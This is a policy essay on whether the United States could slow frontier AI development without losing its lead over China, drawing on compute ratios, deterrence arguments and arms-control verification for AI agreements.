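James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence would not let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for the United States to invade. In Fearon's view, the United States would likewise be unable to overrun China, even after an AI-driven economic boom.

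To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, without being able to rehearse the whole operation. If the rival has 100 weapons in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one could destroy a city. If the chance of destroying each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still almost 10 per cent.

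The rival would also respond, for example by adding decoys, moving launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improved greatly, it could use other means of delivery, such as underwater drones or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A colleague suggested to Fearon that a country worried about AI finding its submarines at sea could keep them in a large lake instead.

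This argument is strongest against the idea of a sudden, complete military victory, which Aschenbrenner's case for racing and *The Manhattan Trap* both assume. It does not rule out other gains. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that China could use it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AI to help small groups make biological weapons and spread distrust, and he concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds.

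Countermeasures also take time. A government can disconnect a computer in an afternoon, but building a new submarine takes years. Fearon's argument therefore depends partly on how well existing forces would hold out during a rapid advance in AI. It does not cover countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, or AI that escapes its owner's control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

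### How fast rivals copy

Recent experience in AI suggests that a technical lead can be brief. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips could run it.

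The gap between American and Chinese AI models has not closed since. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could be as much as nine months. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says only that Chinese models are several months or more behind.

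Some of China's speed comes from American work. Its companies train models on the answers of better American ones, a technique called distillation, and adopt algorithms discovered in the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that if American development stopped, China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months. That implies Chinese companies would advance at one-third to two-thirds of today's American pace without new American models to learn from.

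Theft could close the gap much faster in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but its engineers still had to build their own bomb, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. The thief would still need scarce computing power to run the model and to develop the next one, so chips limit AI programs much as uranium and reactors limited bomb programs in the 1940s.

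### Forethought's case for slowing down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, starts from this difference between models and chips. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing would improve safety and asks whether it would make the United States lose its advantage over China. He concludes that the country can pace and keep its advantage, because its lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead of several years in computing power.

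Parrack puts America's advantage in computing power at about 9 to 1. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in computing power because researchers cannot always split a problem into experiments that run at the same time. The two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is 1.87.

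An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's pace with 29 per cent (1/3.5) of its present research computing. If it used 57 per cent, twice as much as the Chinese laboratory, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety and security.

Computing power also determines how much AI a country can use. With a 9-to-1 advantage and models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. If China spent half its computing power on research and American research used the same amount in total, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 divided by 0.5). If three American laboratories each used as much as all Chinese research, it would have 15 times as much left.

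Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow a company down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier company might have avoided some of these. This evidence comes from one company, and avoiding delays of a few weeks cannot make up for a slowdown of a year. Parrack's point about security is stronger. For example, a racing company with an eight-month lead and a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it to theft would keep an average of 4 months, while a slower company with a six-month lead and a 20 per cent chance of losing it would keep 4.8.

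One weakness of the argument is that it compares research speeds as though each country advanced only by its own efforts. A Chinese laboratory that copies American methods gains more than would be expected from its computing power alone. If an American laboratory slowed to match its rival's research speed, copying could still shrink its lead, although the slower laboratory would also produce less to copy.

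Parrack's figures leave room for a substantial American slowdown, but one as severe as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose would remove most or all of the American margin. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid self-improvement, by about a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this work. By the square-root rule, cutting that to 15 per cent would roughly halve the company's research speed, to about nine-tenths that of Parrack's Chinese laboratory. A 20 per cent cap would make their speeds about equal.

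### If China pools its computing power

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might combine its computing power when the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match the best American one. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips when the paper was written, and it judged that China could match them and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected keeping up to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

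Suppose the largest American laboratory has a fifth of the country's computing power. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, that laboratory has 1.8 times as much as all of China, but under the square-root rule it would be only about 1.3 times as fast as a fully pooled Chinese project. If the ratio were 5 to 1, the two would be equally fast. China could therefore remove most of the research advantage on which Parrack relies by pooling its computing power, unless American companies also worked together.

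If China pooled its chips, they would no longer serve customers, factories or the armed forces. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, and that the rest lets them deploy AI widely and try many approaches. A pooled project would strengthen China's research but slow the spread of AI through its economy, and Ding thinks that spread matters more. Beijing might accept this trade-off in a race for a decisive advantage.

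### If export controls fail

Another objection is that export controls might fail while American companies were going slowly. Restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The American government says that the Chinese company Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented computing power abroad, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

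Most estimates of the national advantage in computing power are lower than Parrack's. RAND's figures for May 2025 put 77 per cent of the total in the United States and 12 per cent in China, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Wang's estimate is about 7 to 1. Rhodium Group, which compares computing power in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, estimates about 6 to 1 without stricter controls and projects a wide range for 2030. The table applies these ratios to Parrack's calculation, assuming that the leading laboratory's advantage is proportional to the country's.

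| National advantage | Basis | Laboratory's advantage | Relative research speed | Share of US computing power needed to match all of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **17 to 1** | 2030: strict controls, weak Chinese chip production | 6.6 | 2.6 | 6% |
| **9 to 1** | Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 11% |
| **6 to 1** | Rhodium Group's figure without stricter controls | 2.3 | 1.5 | 17% |
| **5 to 1** | 2030: strict controls and strong Chinese production, or looser controls and weak production | 1.9 | 1.4 | 20% |
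| **3 to 1** | 2030: looser controls, strong Chinese production | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% |

Parrack's conclusion still holds with the newer figures, but by a smaller margin. At a ratio of 6 to 1, an American laboratory would need 43 per cent of its research computing to match its Chinese counterpart, compared with 29 per cent at 9 to 1. At 3 to 1 it would need 86 per cent, and would quickly lose its lead by pacing. China's chip production matters as much as American policy, since strict and looser controls can both result in a ratio of 5 to 1.

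The United States still spends far more on AI than China, so it could slow its development in 2027 even if the gap narrowed by 2030. Brookings notes that Microsoft alone invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, well above Alibaba's three-year budget. But a government relying on a lead it may lose has to decide in advance what ratio of American to Chinese spending would make it speed up again.

### If the lead disappears by accident

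The remaining objection is that the United States might unintentionally fall behind. AI Futures Project replies that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. This works only if officials notice in time, and they may not, because a laboratory can keep its best model private.

Suppose the American lead is six months, American companies are working at half speed, and a hidden breakthrough lets a Chinese laboratory advance at today's full American pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month. If the United States takes six months to notice and return to full speed, it still has a three-month lead, but if it had stopped completely, it would have no lead left. Slowing down is therefore much safer against surprises than stopping, and good intelligence about Chinese laboratories is as valuable as a large amount of computing power.

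The danger of falling behind is greatest if self-improvement becomes explosive. In the earlier calculation, a laboratory that fell behind a month before its rival's breakthrough could not catch up by working harder, because the rival would be improving many times faster. Parrack's case is strongest if leads matter moderately and last a while. If a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, even a small chance of losing it would matter a great deal, though the danger of losing control would probably be larger too.

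### Signs of a decisive or a fleeting lead

The most useful evidence would be how the gap between American and Chinese models changes as AI does more of the research. If leads are becoming decisive, Chinese companies should take longer to match each new American model, and the difference in ability should grow even when the gap in months does not. If leads are fleeting, rivals will keep matching new models within months despite having a fraction of the computing power. The estimates of four to eight months in August 2026 and six to nine in November hint that the gap is widening, but different people made them using different methods.

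The gap between released models may also differ from the real gap. An outside auditor with access to a laboratory could measure how far its private models are ahead of its released ones and how much additional chips speed up its research. If doubling the chips nearly doubled the speed of research, instead of raising it by about 40 per cent, an advantage in computing power would be much closer to decisive.

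The new restrictions on distillation and rented computing power will partly test how much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and using American chips. If progress slows sharply within a year, much of it depended on them, and the United States can lengthen its lead by withholding them. If it barely slows, the controls offer less protection for a pause than Parrack hopes.

Fearon's argument would be in doubt if AI could reliably track submarines, or if a nuclear-armed state conceded something vital because it no longer trusted its deterrent. If governments rushed to build decoys and new delivery systems, that would show they feared a rival gaining such an advantage but still thought they could counter it.

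## Whether rivals can check each other's restraint

A government that slows its AI companies while they are ahead needs to know whether its rival is slowing down too. In a coordination game, that knowledge can be enough to sustain restraint. Few governments trust an adversary's intentions enough to hold back, but good monitoring lets them rely on the rival's actions instead. Good monitoring also makes secret racing less attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

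### Telling military use from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed in 2023 that two features of a dual-use technology help determine whether states can agree to limit it. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, a state can pass off military work as civilian, so its rival needs closer inspection to detect cheating. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will come across secrets unrelated to the agreement, so governments are less willing to let them in.

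Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some appear twice in their table because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Satellites until about 1970, long-range missiles since then: best prospects | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
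| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology, biotechnology before 1953: agreements possible, usually with close inspection or a narrow scope | Satellites since about 1970, biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: worst prospects |

A change in technology can make agreement easier, as it did with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States wanted a freeze on ballistic missiles. It also wanted inspections of space-launch sites as well as missile sites, because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads as the missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limit missiles.

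Weapons in space became harder to limit by agreement as satellites developed. When the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, satellites had few uses and American analysts thought they would recognise an orbiting bomb. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Some scholars blame worsening relations, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the superpowers still managed to sign a missile treaty in June that year.

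Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not that the inspectors would expose the rest of the country's defences. Biotechnology has become far more widespread than nuclear power. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to violate the ban.

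Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control. The purpose of a military AI system may be visible only in its software, and a state would hesitate to show that software to a rival if its other weapons and its companies used similar software. They suggest restricting how states use AI instead of what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

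Vaynman and Volpe's prediction is less discouraging for a general slowdown than for a ban on military AI. A slowdown would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart, though they would have to distinguish developing a new model from ordinary use of an old one. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their cases, and many plans for monitoring AI begin by counting chips. Inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centre may serve banks, laboratories and the armed forces.

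### When inspection reveals too much

Fear of cheating seems to explain why arms control is rare, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look around. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do. In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon, and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. In each period, a secret effort to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than punishment, and *M* is the most the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses *M* if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the other side detects the attempt. Leaving out a small discount on future gains, the promise can hold if

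[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*M* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With *M* = 3, *G* = 10, *k* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, the other side needs at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is quicker to build, so that *λ* rises to 0.3, the required chance rises to 76 per cent. If *λ* stays at 0.2 but *G* rises to 15, the required chance is 79 per cent.

Spies and satellites may give a state enough information to feel safe in a deal. If they don't, its rival has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where the rival's forces are weak. Suppose that once inspections gave the inspecting state a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, they would also reveal enough to make it prefer attacking to keeping the deal. If it needs a 76 per cent chance to feel safe, no level of inspection suits both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of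 inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however little the two sides trusted each other.

They find this trade-off in three settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers could limit only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, reached after both governments came to think that inspections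 would do them less harm.

These cases cover very different countries and weapons, which makes the explanation more convincing. But a leader who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can still give spying as the reason, and Coe and Vaynman rely partly on what officials said about their motives. They reply that opponents of arms control are persuasive at home mainly because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to answer their objections.

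Nuclear arms control gives AI campaigners a good precedent for limiting large data centres, but a weaker one for checking the work inside them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development", but much of that coordination between the superpowers concerned objects they could count from a distance.

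AI makes both requirements harder to meet. If AI is about to start improving itself quickly, a secret project could succeed sooner (a higher *λ*) and gain more (a higher *G*), so monitoring would have to be better. Inspectors might also learn how to steal a model or where to sabotage a data centre. Deterrence by sabotage makes inspection more dangerous, because a state that accepts inspectors may be helping its rival choose a target.

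### What inspectors could see

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A chip of the 2023 generation draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can find a data center that large, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Sales and customs records help show how many chips a country has, although smuggling and China's own production leave large gaps.

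None of this shows what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that looking only at an AI company's public products does not help much either. A state could use a private model for cyberattacks or dangerous research, and a model's answers do not show how its developer trained it.

Inspectors could instead check records of a model's training. The developer would store sealed copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some of the stretches between copies at random and repeat them on computers that neither side could tamper with alone. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, checking 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified stretch. If it had falsified only 1 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. This method would not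 find chips that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need a reliable count of its chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and combines them into six largely independent layers. The layers use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, for example through whistleblower protection. If six fully independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. Real layers would be less independent, because the same government could threaten its engineers and tamper with its machines. Many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined state.

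| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power use** | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Does not show what they compute | Usable now |
| **Sales and customs records** | Many of the chips a country has acquired | Smuggling and domestic production | Usable now, with large gaps |
| **Visits to data centres** | Whether declared chips are there | May expose secrets | Usable now if the host agrees |
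| **Repeating samples of training** | Whether records match the declared work | Misses undeclared chips | Needs development and secure computers |
| **Devices attached to chips** | How much and what kind of work chips do | The host may tamper with them | Needs development and testing |
| **Security features inside chips** | Where a chip is or what it may run | Older chips lack them, and a state could break them | Partly available, not proven against states |
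| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Hidden projects | Witnesses may be afraid to speak | Usable now, least reliable in closed states |

Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative technological advances. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the monitoring that another has designed. Governments could run these before any treaty exists, and the results would be better evidence of readiness than a list of promising methods.

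The hardest part of verification is proving compliance without exposing secrets, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative regards as essential to an ideal scheme. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could do this for both states and companies. To solve a similar problem with nuclear weapons, American, Russian and international experts worked from 1996 to 2002 on equipment that would measure a container of weapons material and display only whether it passed. The two governments never used it, so they may not let even a well-designed device near their secrets.

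Some research would probably escape any of these methods. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, work that took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 two years later and 1,200 after four. A limit on chips would have to keep falling to stay effective, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. Inspectors also can't stop someone from copying a finished model and using it elsewhere. Even at a large site, development and ordinary use are becoming harder to tell apart, because much training now consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing in that process goes into producing answers, as it does when the model serves customers.

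Some governments may also think they don't need an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead. That would be hard to achieve, given how many restricted chips have reached China and how much its companies learn from American models. This approach also does nothing to reassure China.

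### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The United States promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November".

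The two governments also used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text called it AI throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows that one government's account of a meeting is weak evidence of what the other accepted. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

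Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, called for AI to stay "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention weapons.

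| Subject | Source of the claim |
|---|---|
| **Dialogue on AI risks and benefits** | Written texts of both governments, September |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | Written texts of both governments, September |
| **Calling AI "super intelligence"** | The White House, September |
| **AI "always under human control"** | Chinese account, November |
| **Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI** | Bessent's spoken account, November |

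The written commitments require the two governments only to talk, not to hold anything back. The spoken commitment would be a real limit, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A person can be "involved" by approving each attack or by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. American policy does not require approval of each attack, so Bessent's words either go further than that policy or mean very little.

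Checking a promise to keep humans in control of weapons would be extremely difficult. An inspector would need access to the systems that armies use to command their weapons, which are among their most closely guarded secrets, and a software update could remove the requirement for human approval after the inspector left. Such a promise can still last if each side would keep it anyway. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, and Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need to do so in November 2024. Leaders have much less reason to keep a person in charge of intercepting incoming missiles, where a few seconds matter.

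### Whether hostility prevents agreement

Arms control does not require good relations. Friendly states have little need to limit each other's weapons, and several Cold War agreements followed dangerous crises. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostility increases the value of a deal by making an arms race or a war more likely, but it also makes any secret that an inspector learns more dangerous, as Iraq's experience shows. Hostile states should therefore be able to agree on limits they can monitor from outside, but struggle to agree on any that require inspectors.

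The events of 2026 broadly fit this. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China just before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two leaders still met and discussed guardrails, but nothing they have put in writing so far requires inspection. Lack of interest in limits would produce the same result. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the leaders' disagreement that day, and a government that does not want limits has no reason to negotiate over how to check them.

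In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that adversaries become willing to try monitored agreements when domestic politics change, such as through a new leader or social unrest. Such change makes a rival's future behaviour harder to predict. States that had relied on informal understandings may then write down a lightly monitored agreement in case those understandings break down. States that had expected to be deceived may take a chance on an agreement with intensive inspection. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits the second pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed it two years later.

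If this is right, friendlier summits matter less than a change that makes each government reconsider what the other will do, which the 2028 American presidential election will bring. Negotiators could use a sudden chance to negotiate a treaty only if the monitoring equipment already worked, which is a reason to develop it even while neither president wants a treaty.

### A first limit that each side could check

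Coe and Vaynman compare two ways to stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check a ban on producing the nuclear material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. Data centres are the AI equivalent of the large plants, and a first agreement should leave out algorithms and military software.

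The easiest step would be for Washington and Beijing to notify each other before training runs above a certain size, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do before launching long-range ballistic missiles. They could also exchange lists of all their data centres above, say, 100 megawatts and check them against their own satellite images. Neither measure would slow either side down, but mismatches between the lists and the images would show how much each side can detect.

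The two countries could then cap the computing power that each used to develop frontier models at the listed sites. Inspectors would have to check the work inside, so the countries might agree to do all such development in separate buildings with no military or commercial customers. This would be expensive, but inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

Cheaters would have to build elsewhere. A hidden project with 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, which its owner could divide among ten sites of 7 megawatts each. If the other side had a 20 per cent chance of finding each site within a year, it would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site were only 5 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would be 40 per cent. Even with the higher odds, detection may come too late if a lead of a few months is decisive, so power and network monitoring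 would have to be continuous.

A moderate cap would be easier to enforce than a ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons give less advantage when both sides already have many. A small secret AI project would likewise gain less on a rival that had slowed down than on one that had stopped.

The existing American chip controls would give China a reason to hide chips even if it meant to keep the agreement. An honest list would include chips it obtained in spite of the controls, and would help Washington find the suppliers. But if China left those chips off, Washington might take the missing chips as a sign of a secret project. To get a truthful list, the United States would probably have to promise not to use it to enforce export controls.
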